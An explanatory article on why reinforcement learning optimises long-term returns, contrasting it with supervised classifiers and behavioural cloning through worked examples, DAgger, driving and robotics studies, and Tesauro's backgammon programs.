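# Why reinforcement learning optimises long-term outcomes, and when it outperforms single-step classifiers

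## Two training objectives: labelling examples and choosing actions

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. Engineers train it on a fixed set of examples with correct labels, a method called supervised learning. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for choosing actions in sequence. The learner acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the learner's behaviour to maximise the total reward over time.

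Many tasks fit both descriptions. In chess, a model can be trained to predict the move a strong player would make, which treats the move as a label, or to choose moves that help it win, which treats the move as an action with consequences. Researchers have tried both approaches in driving, board games, robotics, recommendation and language modelling, and neither is always better. Much of the difference in their results follows from the quantity that each kind of training maximises or minimises.

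### States, actions and rewards

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes a practice problem called Taxi, in which a taxi drives around a grid of 25 squares, picks up a passenger at one of four marked places and drops the passenger at another. A state is everything about the learner's situation at one step that matters for what comes next. In Taxi, the state consists of the taxi's position, the passenger's location (one of the four places or the taxi) and the destination, which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The six actions are moving in each of four directions, picking up and dropping off. The learner loses 1 point for each action, earns 20 for delivering the passenger and receives a penalty of 10 for trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

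Ordinary moves in Taxi all cost the same single point, whether the cab heads towards the passenger or away. The reward of one step therefore carries no information about which way to drive. Good driving differs from bad only in the return, the sum of the rewards from a step onward. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor g between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + g³·r₃ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the discount factor, g, two roles. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction could go on for ever, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With g = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Another interpretation treats 1 − g as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step, so that it is expected to last about 1/(1 − g) steps. This number is the horizon, the number of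 steps over which consequences count. A discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of about 10 steps, and 0.99 gives about 100. For a machine that acts every tenth of a second, 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds. At g = 0, only the immediate reward counts, even though the method may still be called reinforcement learning.

Discounting shrinks rewards gradually, so those beyond the horizon can still affect the agent's choices. Plaat's sample program for Taxi sets the discount factor g to 0.7, which gives a horizon of little more than three steps, although driving from corner to corner takes more moves than that. A reward of twenty points that is ten steps away shrinks to about 0.56, but it still guides the cab because there is no competing reward nearby.

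When a smaller reward is available sooner, the best action can depend on the discount factor, g. Suppose "take" gives a reward of 1 now and ends the episode, while "invest" gives 0, then 0 again, then 10. The return from taking is 1 at any discount factor. The return from investing is 10g², which is 8.1 when g is 0.9. The two returns are equal when g is about 0.32, and below that taking is better, even though the algorithm and rewards are unchanged. A reinforcement learner optimises long-term outcomes because its designers wrote a sum over future steps into the objective and chose a discount factor large enough for the distant rewards to matter.

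### A fixed dataset and a self-made one

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers inside a model, its parameters. A classifier with N examples, each an input x and its correct label y, minimises an average loss. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log p(y | x; θ)

The loss is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. A reinforcement learner maximises an expected return:

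J(θ) = E( r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + … )

The letter E denotes an average, taken here over trajectories, which are sequences of states, actions and rewards that the policy itself produces. This dependence on the policy is the most fundamental difference between the two formulas. In the classifier's loss, θ affects only the predictions and the examples stay fixed, whereas in the return θ also affects which states the learner visits. Changing the policy therefore changes the next batch of experience. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in a physical machine, whose sensor readings depend on how it has just moved.

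Plaat points out that successive samples in reinforcement learning depend on one another and on the learner's current behaviour, so training can cycle or settle on a mediocre policy. A fixed dataset avoids this problem, which is a large part of why classifiers are easier to train.

Engineers can also use a classifier to choose actions. In behavioural cloning, they record what a demonstrator did in each state and train the model to predict it. The loss counts each wrong prediction once, in the states the demonstrator visited, and does not account for where a wrong action would lead. In driving, for example, small errors carry the car into unfamiliar positions, where the model makes more errors.

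Suppose the take-or-invest logs come from 100 people, of whom 90 took the 1 and 10 invested. A model trained on these logs minimises its cross-entropy loss by giving "take" a probability of 0.9. A program that always outputs the most likely label earns 1. A program that draws its action from the learned probabilities earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8.1 = 1.71 on average (with g = 0.9, as in the rest of the example), the same as the 100 people's average. Another million logs from similar people would change neither figure, because the model already predicts human choices as well as it can. A learner that maximises the return always invests and earns 8.1.

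Plaat concludes from cases like this that the teacher sets an upper limit on the pupil in supervised learning but not in reinforcement learning. The claim about supervised learning is slightly too strong. If 90 of the 100 people had invested, the group would have averaged 7.39, while a classifier that outputs the most likely label would have earned 8.1. Choosing the majority label removes scattered mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake that most of the demonstrators share or supply an action that none of them tried.

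### The contextual bandit

The contextual bandit is a setting between labelling and full reinforcement learning. Murphy's main example is online advertising, where the state describes the web page a visitor is looking at, the action is the choice of advertisement, and the reward is a click. The choice affects the reward but not which page comes next, so each case is independent of the others, as it is for a classifier.

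The learner is not given a label. It observes only whether the advertisement it showed drew a click, and learns nothing about the ones it did not show. If it knew the result for every advertisement, the problem would be ordinary supervised learning. Without that information, it has to show some advertisements whose appeal it does not yet know. A bandit therefore needs exploration, which means trying actions to learn their results, but it does not need a discount factor to weigh one state against the next.

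Actions can have long-term effects even in this setting. In a clinical trial, another of Murphy's examples, treating one patient with a new drug changes what the doctor knows, though it doesn't affect which patient comes next. Murphy shows that the learner's knowledge can be treated as a state, which makes finding the best way to explore a sequential problem.

Take-or-invest is close to this border because it contains only one real decision. A bandit learner whose reward is the first payment would take the 1. If its designers waited for all three payments and used their discounted total as the reward, it would learn to invest without needing any method for handling later states. Long-term results alone therefore don't require full reinforcement learning. It is needed when the learner makes further choices between an action and its result, because the action's value then depends on those choices.

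### Value and the Bellman equation

The value of a state is the expected return from it under a given policy. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking that action in that state and following the policy from then on. "Invest", for example, has a reward of 0 but a value of 8.1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value first among its practical pitfalls.

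Computing a value directly would mean following every possible future to its end. The mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, found a shorter way, which rests on the fact that a return consists of the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after it. In the form that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives, with V for the value of a state under the best policy and s′ for the next state, the Bellman equation reads

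V(s) = max over a of ( r(s, a) + g · E V(s′) )

The equation for actions has the same build:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + g · E( max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) )

Both express a value in terms of the values one step later, so we can use them to solve take-or-invest by working backwards from the end. After investing, the learner passes through two waiting states. The second leads straight to the payment of 10, so its value is 10. The first pays nothing and leads to the second, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. At the start, investing is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and taking is worth 1.

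Once the learner has these numbers, it can act well without looking further ahead. It compares 8.1 with 1 and picks the larger, just as a classifier picks the label with the highest score. The scores already account for long-term outcomes, so a network that answers in a single pass, without simulating anything, can behave with foresight.

The scores hold only for the policy that produced them. If the learner could abandon its investment in a waiting state, and its policy was to do so, investing would be worth nothing, and its score would rise only as the later decisions improved. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a late reward is called the credit assignment problem. Supervised learning does not face this problem when every example has a label.

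### Planning and learning by trial

Someone who has the payment schedule for take-or-invest can do the calculation above on paper without investing anything first. This is called planning, which means using a model of the environment to work out the consequences of several options and choose an action. When the model is known and there are few states, dynamic programming finds the best policy exactly. One version, value iteration, repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state until the values stop changing.

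This becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Plaat puts chess at about 10⁴⁷ positions, so a chess program searches possible moves to a limited depth and estimates the outcome beyond that. In other problems, nobody can write down a model, so the learner must act and learn from the rewards it receives. It can, for example, average the returns that followed each action, or use temporal-difference learning, which corrects an estimate with the estimate from the next step. The learner can also combine planning and learning by building a model from its experience and then planning with it. This usually takes fewer trials in the real environment if the model is accurate, but Plaat notes that accurate models are hard to build.

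Learning by trial also requires exploration when rewards are delayed. A learner whose estimates all start at zero might try "take" first and receive 1. If it always picks the action with the highest estimate, it will keep choosing "take" for ever. Plaat compares this to a person new to a neighbourhood who finds one route to the supermarket and never tries another. Trying another takes extra time that day but may reveal a shorter route for all later trips.

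The simplest remedy, called ε-greedy, picks a random action in a small fraction ε of cases. In Murphy's version, with two actions and ε = 0.1, the action with the higher estimate has a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05, however close the estimates are. Boltzmann exploration makes the probabilities depend on how far apart the estimates are. In one of Murphy's tables, estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 give probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, while estimates of 1 and 9 lead to almost no exploration.

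With ε-greedy at these settings, a learner that currently prefers to take would invest about once in 20 attempts and quickly find the reward of 10. If it had to choose to hold the investment at each of the three steps, and preferred to quit each time, it would reach the 10 with a probability of 0.05³, or once in 8,000 attempts. Random exploration works poorly when a long chain of actions is rewarded only at the end, and this is a common reason why a correct long-term objective still produces poor behaviour in practice.

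### Two gradients side by side

Most modern systems, classifiers and policies alike, are neural networks, and training changes their parameters in small steps along a gradient, the direction in which the objective improves fastest. For the classifier that direction is

−∇L = (1/N) · Σ ∇ log p(y | x; θ)

Each example pushes up the log-probability of its correct label, and every example pushes with the same weight.

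For the return, the difficulty is that θ sits inside the process that generates the data. The way round it takes three steps. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product: the probability of the starting state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each next state. Secondly, the gradient of any probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, which turns the gradient of the average return into an average that a program can estimate from samples. Lastly, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain θ. What remains is the policy gradient:

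∇J = E( Σ gᵗ · Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) )

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the policy's probability for the action at step t, and Gₜ is the return from that step onward. Gₜ excludes rewards from before step t because the action could not have affected them. The learner can estimate this expression without a model of the environment.

Both gradients use the gradient of the log-probability of a label or action. Classifier training computes it for supplied labels and weights them all equally. The policy gradient computes it for actions the policy sampled and weights each one by how well things turned out afterwards.

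In take-or-invest, let p be the probability of investing, controlled by a single parameter through the logistic function. The classifier's gradient on the 100 logs is 0.1 − p, so training stops at p = 0.1, where the gradient is zero. The policy gradient is p · (1 − p) · (8.1 − 1), which is about 0.64 at p = 0.1. It is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so it keeps moving the policy towards investing from the point where the classifier stops. It is also zero at p = 0, because a policy that never invests receives no evidence in favour of investing.

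In its plain form, the policy gradient also raises the probability of taking whenever the learner takes, because a return of 1 is a positive weight. Investing still becomes more likely on average, because each of its updates has a weight of 8.1. Murphy names the high variance of these gradient estimates as the method's main drawback. A standard improvement subtracts a baseline, usually the value of the state, from every return. With p = 0.1 that value is 1.71, so taking now has a weight of −0.71 and investing a weight of +6.39. The average gradient is unchanged, but an action now gains probability only if it turned out better than expected.

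### The same network under both objectives

The same network, with an output for "take" and an output for "invest", can serve as the classifier or as the policy. The two differ in their training target and in where their data come from, so nobody could tell from a trained network's architecture which one it was.

Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, derive a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected return that depends on the policy and a set of data. With the data fixed, the bound is the behavioural cloning objective plus a constant. Raising the bound by changing the data means favouring trajectories that have high returns and stay fairly close to the policy's current behaviour. On this account, many reinforcement learning algorithms alternate between finding good data and copying it.

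One crude way to find good data, which they mention, is to keep only the best tenth of the experience. Applied to the 100 logs, this keeps only those of the ten people who invested, so an ordinary classifier trained on them with an ordinary loss learns to invest every time. A gentler way is to weight each log by its return. The ten investors' logs then have a total weight of 81, and the others have a total of 90, so a policy trained to copy the weighted logs invests 47% of the time. Collecting new logs from that policy and weighting them the same way raises the share to 88%, and another round raises it to 98%.

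So a classifier can learn long-term behaviour, but only if something in the pipeline has measured long-term results. If the logs had recorded only the first payment, the best tenth would all have been people who took the 1. Selecting by results also confuses skill with luck. A gamble that pays 20 once in a hundred tries and otherwise nothing is worth 0.2 on average, yet its few winners would top the list. The method also loses some of the ease of supervised training. Eysenbach and colleagues caution that repeated rounds of copying may be less stable than a single round on a fixed dataset.

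## Driving: small copying errors that accumulate

ALVINN was a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van in the late 1980s. Dean Pomerleau, who built it at Carnegie Mellon University, treated steering as a labelling task. The network took a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and a coarse range-finder reading, and output one of 45 directions, from sharp left to sharp right. For the first version, described in *ALVINN*, a program drew 1,200 artificial road scenes and labelled each with the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. On new artificial scenes, the network came within two directions of the correct one about 90% of the time. It also drove the real van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

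The artificial scenes showed the road from many positions and angles, so some of them taught the network how to return to the centre. When Pomerleau switched to behavioural cloning, a person drove the van for about five minutes while the network learned to predict the steering from the current image. He explained in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network would get no examples of how to recover after straying.

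He solved this by using software to shift every camera frame seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, and to adjust the driver's steering direction to suit each new position. With these 14 extra examples per frame, the network learned to drive on several kinds of road, including stretches it had not seen, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. The extra steering labels could be calculated with geometry because the van was on an empty road. It would be much harder to calculate what a driver should do after cutting in front of another car.

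### How errors add up over a drive

Suppose a cloned policy chooses the wrong action in a fraction e of the states that the expert visits, and a drive lasts T steps. Each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst. From a test on recordings of the expert, we would expect about T·e wrong actions per drive, but Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the actual total penalty can grow with the square of T.

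Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in familiar states. If the error rate is the same at every step, the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most e. After the mistake, the car may be somewhere that no demonstration covers, and e no longer describes how often the policy errs. In the worst case, every step from there to the end costs 1. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1, and adding up the possibilities gives

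extra cost ≤ e · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e · T(T + 1)/2 ≤ e · T²

The expected number of spoiled steps depends on how many steps one mistake affects. If a mistake spoils only the step where it happens, a policy with e = 0.01 loses an average of 1 step in 100. If a mistake also spoils every later step, step t is good only if the policy has made no mistake up to and including that step, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. Summing 1 − 0.99ᵗ over 100 steps gives an expected loss of about 37 steps.

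| Error rate e | Steps T | Loss if a mistake costs one step | Loss if a mistake spoils the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 2 | 114 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the length of the drive almost quadruples the loss in the last column. At the higher rate, the loss only triples, because many drives have already gone wrong and the loss can't exceed the number of steps.

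Real tasks usually lie between the two columns. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence, using each prediction as the next input. His formula gives about 29 mistakes for e = 0.01 and T = 100. The formula applies when one error reverses every later answer until another error reverses them back, so some errors undo the damage from earlier ones.

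Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road, the expert needs a few steps to return to the centre, so u might be 3. At the edge of a cliff, u could be as large as T. They prove that a policy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most u·T·e, where e is the policy's error rate in the states it visits itself. The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each of the T replacements changes the action with probability e, and each change adds at most u. With u = 3, the 100-step drive loses at most 3 steps. This guarantee doesn't cover behavioural cloning, which measures and reduces e only in the expert's states.

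### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the missing labels:

1. The expert performs the task, and a classifier learns to predict the expert's actions.
2. The classifier performs the task and makes its own mistakes.
3. The expert labels every state the classifier reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
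4. The new examples join the old ones, and a new classifier trains on all of them.
5. The cycle repeats, and the engineers keep the classifier that does best in validation.

In an optional variant, the expert also controls some steps in the early rounds, so that a poor first classifier does not fill the dataset with situations that a better one would never lead to.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to u·T, at least one of the classifiers has an extra cost of no more than u·T·e′ plus a constant, where e′ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected. The extra cost therefore grows linearly with T, provided that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, which keeps u small, and the model is flexible enough to copy the expert in both good and bad positions, which keeps e′ small.

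One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. A human supplied the steering, and a simple linear model learned to copy it from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the human's laps were very similar. With an earlier algorithm by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually replaces the expert with a random mixture of learned policies, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each.

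Cloning failed differently in Super Mario Bros., where the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy therefore had no example of what to do when Mario was pressed against one, and he often stayed there. DAgger added those situations to the training data, and the policy learned to get out of them. The best DAgger policy travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of a full length of 4,200 to 4,300.

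The gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, where the model read a word letter by letter and used its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Accuracy was 83.6% with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, since the image of the next letter stays the same.

DAgger uses no reward. On-policy data, meaning data from the states the learner itself reaches, were enough to correct the compounding error. The foresight came from the expert, which in the Mario experiment was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each action exactly. DAgger transferred some of the expert's skill to a classifier that saw only the current image and a short history. DAgger requires an expert that is available throughout training and can label the situations the learner gets into.

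### Teaching robots to retry

People find it awkward to label actions while a machine does something else. HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets a person watch the robot and take over when it gets into trouble. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes what the person does after taking over. The operator first moves the robot back to a familiar position, then completes the current part of the task, and the episode ends there. The robot trains on these recordings with the same imitation objective as before.

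When a robot moves back, it undoes progress, so a judge who scored each movement separately would mark it down. Moving back helps because returning to a familiar position is usually easier than finishing a delicate operation from an unfamiliar one, and the robot can then try again. If each attempt succeeds half the time and the robot always recovers from a failure, three attempts raise the chance of success to 87.5%. Ordinary demonstrations rarely teach recovery. Hu and colleagues found it in only 3.68% of episodes in a sample from DROID, a widely used collection of robot recordings.

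Their two-armed robot hung a shirt on a hanger and put it on a rack in 78.3% of 60 trials, after 5 hours of data collection. An earlier project, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75.0% with about 89 hours of clean demonstrations. The setups were similar but not identical, and chance could easily explain a three-point gap over 60 trials, so the result is evidence of shorter data collection more than of a better final policy. A more controlled comparison on their own robot showed a smaller reduction in data. The method needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations to reach the same performance, and it also outperformed HG-DAgger.

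### When cloning avoids the quadratic cost

The quadratic bound starts from the share of steps that are wrong, but the same share of mistakes can be spread across drives in different ways. Suppose 1% of all steps are wrong across many 100-step drives. If the mistakes are scattered at random, 63% of the drives contain at least one. If they are concentrated, one drive in a hundred may be wrong at every step while the other 99 have no mistakes. When a single mistake can ruin a drive, scattered mistakes can therefore ruin far more drives.

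Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, take this into account by analysing whole trajectories. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section. Summed over one demonstration, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy would produce the expert's entire sequence of actions. A policy with a low loss is therefore likely to reproduce whole drives without a deviation. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, their bound on the loss is, up to a constant,

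R · log|Π| / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of demonstrated trajectories and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task does not appear. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals T and the bound grows linearly, as DAgger's does when mistakes are easy to repair.

This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose bound holds for any given error rate e. Foster and colleagues ask how much a policy loses after a given number of demonstrations. Their answer assumes that one of the available policies matches the expert exactly. It also assumes that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, because separate parameters for each step bring back the quadratic growth. Finally, it assumes that the expert's actions are not random. With a random expert and rewards at every step, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general,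 although a condition similar to a small u removes it. Under the same assumptions, they prove that methods such as DAgger can't improve on cloning unless the set of policies has further helpful structure.

Experiments tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, with experts trained by reinforcement learning. Episodes ranged from 50 to 500 steps for the robot and from 50 to 300 for the game. When the total reward was scaled to the same range, longer episodes did not increase the cloned policy's loss.

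An exact match is the hardest requirement to meet in practice. A linear model that takes a tiny image of a kart track as input almost certainly can't reproduce a human's steering exactly, however many laps it is trained on.

### Experts who know more than the learner

A mismatch also arises when the expert has information that the learner lacks. Engineers often create this mismatch on purpose by training an expert in a simulator, where it can read the exact position and speed of everything, and then training a second policy to copy it from camera images alone. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with reinforcement learning directly from images, using a simulated walker, dog and humanoid.

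When the simulated bodies moved exactly as commanded, DAgger gave the best final performance on all three and learned faster than reinforcement learning, even counting the expert's training time. Cloning kept up on the walker but fell behind on the dog and the humanoid. The experiment shows that learning to act from exact information and then learning to see can be easier than learning both at once. It doesn't show that copying can replace reinforcement learning, because the experts were trained by reinforcement learning.

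Song and colleagues also varied the task length from 50 to 450 steps. Cloning's shortfall grew strongly with length, while DAgger's grew less. Foster and colleagues had found almost no such growth in similar tasks where the learner could match its expert. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification (when no available policy can match the expert) may be a more basic cause of compounding error than a shortage of demonstrations. The two groups ran separate experiments, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

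When they added random noise to the movements of the humanoid and the dog, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger at higher noise levels, and its lead generally grew with the noise. According to their theory, if bodies move predictably, each new image narrows down the true state, and the learner soon has almost as much information as the expert. Random motion keeps making earlier images out of date, so the learner's estimate of the state stays uncertain while the expert's does not.

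Missing information is particularly harmful to a policy that copies a better-informed expert. An expert who can see around a blind bend might take it fast whenever the road is clear. A policy that copies this driver without seeing around the bend would also take it fast most of the time, including when a stopped car is hidden there. A reinforcement learner with the same limited view would crash occasionally in training and learn to slow down, because its objective is to do well with the information it has rather than to match the expert.

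Changing the expert can also help. In a test environment with moderate noise, Song and colleagues found that students performed better when they learned from experts trained with more noise than the test environment had. Such an expert acts more similarly across similar states, so a student that confuses two of those states makes a smaller error.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that memory can produce the same kind of mismatch. Many cloned robot policies predict a series of movements and carry out several before looking again. The usual explanation for why this works is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. In a simulated furniture-assembly task, policies that saw only the last two frames and learned from a person's demonstrations did best when they carried out several movements at a time. When the demonstrations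 came from a program whose actions depended only on the current situation, looking again after every movement worked best.

People pause, count and remember plans, but a policy with two frames of memory can't tell how long it has been pausing. Some robots hovered over a table leg, repeating the approach without grasping it. Three rounds of HG-DAgger corrected missed insertions but not this behaviour, because on-policy corrections can't repair a policy that lacks the information the corrections depend on. With only 100 demonstrations, compounding error had a clear effect on the best number of movements, but with 200 or more, the demonstrator's memory mattered much more.

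### Cloning and reinforcement learning in indoor navigation

*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Meng Song, 2025) compared the two training methods in Habitat, a simulator of real buildings. The agent receives a camera view and the direction and distance to a goal. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. One agent was trained to copy the shortest paths computed by a planner. The other was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Both had the same network architecture and trained in the same four buildings, with 2,000 pairs of start and goal positions in each.

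On pairs from the training set, the cloned agent reached the goal about 96% of the time, nearly always by the shortest path, and its paths scored 13% better than PPO's. On new pairs in the same buildings, PPO succeeded 96.75% of the time and cloning did worse. PPO also did better in 14 buildings neither agent had seen. When Song doubled the number of demonstrations, cloning nearly matched PPO on a score that rewards short paths, but it still reached the goal less often.

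Song's explanation is that PPO learns from its failed attempts and can combine pieces of them into new routes, while cloning learns only what shortest paths look like. But PPO also trained in the states it reached itself, including those after a wrong turn, while the cloned agent trained only on perfect routes. Some or all of PPO's advantage could therefore come from training on its own states, as DAgger's did in the kart race. The experiment can't rule out this simpler explanation because it didn't include an agent trained with DAgger, which would have had on-policy data without a reward.

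The reward also removed much of the need to plan ahead. Besides a bonus for arriving, PPO received a reward at every step for reducing its walking distance to the goal, which the simulator calculated from a map of the building. Walking distance already accounts for walls and detours, so even an agent with a short horizon will arrive if it keeps reducing that distance. When Song removed this part of the reward, PPO failed completely. PPO's result is therefore good evidence that learning from one's own attempts helps in new situations, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can discover a long route from a reward given only at the end.

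Learning by trial also requires a lot of experience. Song cites earlier work in which PPO became almost perfect in unfamiliar buildings after 2.5 billion steps. At ten decisions a second, a car would have to drive continuously for nearly eight years to take that many steps, and it would crash often in its early attempts. This kind of training therefore takes place in simulators. Song notes that general-purpose agents trained without any demonstrations fail at most tasks. One exception Song lists is work by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) on self-play driving, in which simulated cars learn by driving among one another. Song thinks the exceptions depend on carefully chosen inputs and rewards.

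## Backgammon: expert labels against self-play

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained neural networks to play backgammon in two ways. Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games, and TD-Gammon learned from the results of games it played against itself. The two programs had the same author and shared some of their inputs, so they come closer to a controlled comparison than most pairs of systems.

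In backgammon, two players roll dice and move their checkers around the board in opposite directions. The first player to take all their checkers off the board wins, and the win counts double (a gammon) if the opponent has not taken any off. A player can hit a checker that stands alone, which sends it back to the far end of the board, or build blocks that hold the opponent up. There are 21 different rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each. Looking three turns ahead therefore means examining about 70 million positions, so a program of that period had to judge positions well without much search.

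Neurogammon's inputs were the number of checkers at each location and some features that Tesauro designed by hand, such as the strength of a blockade. It won the backgammon competition at the first Computer Olympiad with five wins and no losses. *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989) describes it as the first learning program to win a tournament.

### Learning from successive predictions

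TD-Gammon's network takes a position and estimates how the game will end. For simplicity, suppose it has a single output, the probability that White wins. To choose a move, the program scores the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best score for the side to play. The network starts with random weights and plays both sides.

Nobody tells the network which moves were good, and the only reward is the result of the game. Temporal-difference learning spreads this result over the earlier positions by comparing successive estimates. If the estimate rises from one position to the next, the earlier one was probably too low. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives this rule for changing the weights w after step t:

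wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α · (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) · Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ · ∇Yₖ  (summed over k from 1 to t)

Yₜ is the estimate for the position at step t, ∇Yₖ is the gradient of the estimate for position k, and the bracket is the prediction error. The learning rate α sets the size of the change. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error reaches earlier positions. The current position gets all of it, the previous one gets a share λ, the one before that λ², and so on. When the game ends, the result z (1 if White won, 0 if Black won) replaces Yₜ₊₁.

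Suppose the last three positions of a game have estimates of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.55, and then White wins. Let α be 0.1 and λ be 0.7, the settings in Tesauro's *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), and let each position have its own weight, so that changing one estimate does not change the others.

1. The second estimate is 0.10 higher than the first, so the first rises by 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010.
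2. The third estimate is 0.05 lower than the second. The second falls by 0.005, and the first falls by 0.7 × 0.005 = 0.0035.
3. White wins, which is 0.45 more than the third estimate. The third rises by 0.045, the second by 0.7 × 0.045 = 0.0315, and the first by 0.7² × 0.045 = 0.022.

The total changes depend on λ:

| Position | Estimate | Change with λ = 0 | Change with λ = 0.7 | Change with λ = 1 |
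|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | +0.010 | +0.029 | +0.050 |
| Second | 0.60 | −0.005 | +0.027 | +0.040 |
| Third | 0.55 | +0.045 | +0.045 | +0.045 |

With λ = 0, the win raises the estimate of only the third and last position. The second position's estimate moves towards that higher value when a later game passes through both positions again. A real network uses the same weights for all positions, so the later game only needs to reach similar ones.

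With λ = 1, every estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the final result. Tesauro points out that this is the same as supervised learning with the result as the label for every position in the game. This learner is a classifier, but its labels are who won rather than which move an expert would make, and its examples come from its own play.

The result of one game is a noisy label, because a player with a good position can lose through bad rolls. The next estimate is less noisy, since it draws on many earlier games, but it can be systematically wrong, especially early in training. Intermediate values of λ balance noise against systematic error. The rule has no discount factor, so a win counts fully however many moves it takes, and the horizon is the whole game.

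### The same network with both kinds of training

Tesauro's closest comparison used identical networks with 198 inputs that described only where the checkers were. Some learned by self-play, while others learned from more than 15,000 positions to score an expert's chosen move above the alternatives. Both groups then played 10,000 games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program about as strong as a typical commercial program.

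The best self-play network won 66.2% of its games and the best expert-trained network won 59.4%. Tesauro estimated that a decent intermediate player would win about 60% and an expert about 75%, while an untrained network won about 1%. In a 10,000-game match between the two trained networks, the self-play network won 55%. This network had 40 hidden units, the internal units between input and output, and trained for 200,000 games. It also tied with Neurogammon over 10,000 games, even though Neurogammon had the hand-designed features. In a thesis, Boyan used his own implementation to confirm that self-play could produce a strong backgammon network.

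The expert-trained networks were nevertheless better at predicting the expert's move on 500 test positions, so anyone choosing between the networks by labelling accuracy would have chosen the weaker player. Scoring by agreement with an expert also gives credit for copying harmless habits, and it penalises a disastrous move no more than one nearly as good as the expert's.

After watching the networks play, Tesauro suggested another reason for the difference. The expert-trained networks built blocks, as the expert did, and this often led to complicated positions that they couldn't evaluate, much as a driving model trained by imitation strays into unfamiliar states. The self-play networks tended to run and hit, and they had trained on the positions that this style produced. The explanation fits the games, but Tesauro didn't test it separately, for example by asking the expert to label positions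 from the network's own games.

Self-play also produced hundreds of times more positions than the expert had labelled, since 200,000 games at the usual 50 to 60 moves each contain at least 10 million. Some of its advantage could therefore come from the amount of data. Gammontool's algorithm also took over for both sides once the players could no longer hit each other, so the results did not reflect the self-play network's poor racing. In separate experiments on such races, networks that had learned from an expert did about as well as self-play networks or slightly better. The advantage of self-play appeared in the more complex part of the game, where a move's consequences are harder to foresee.

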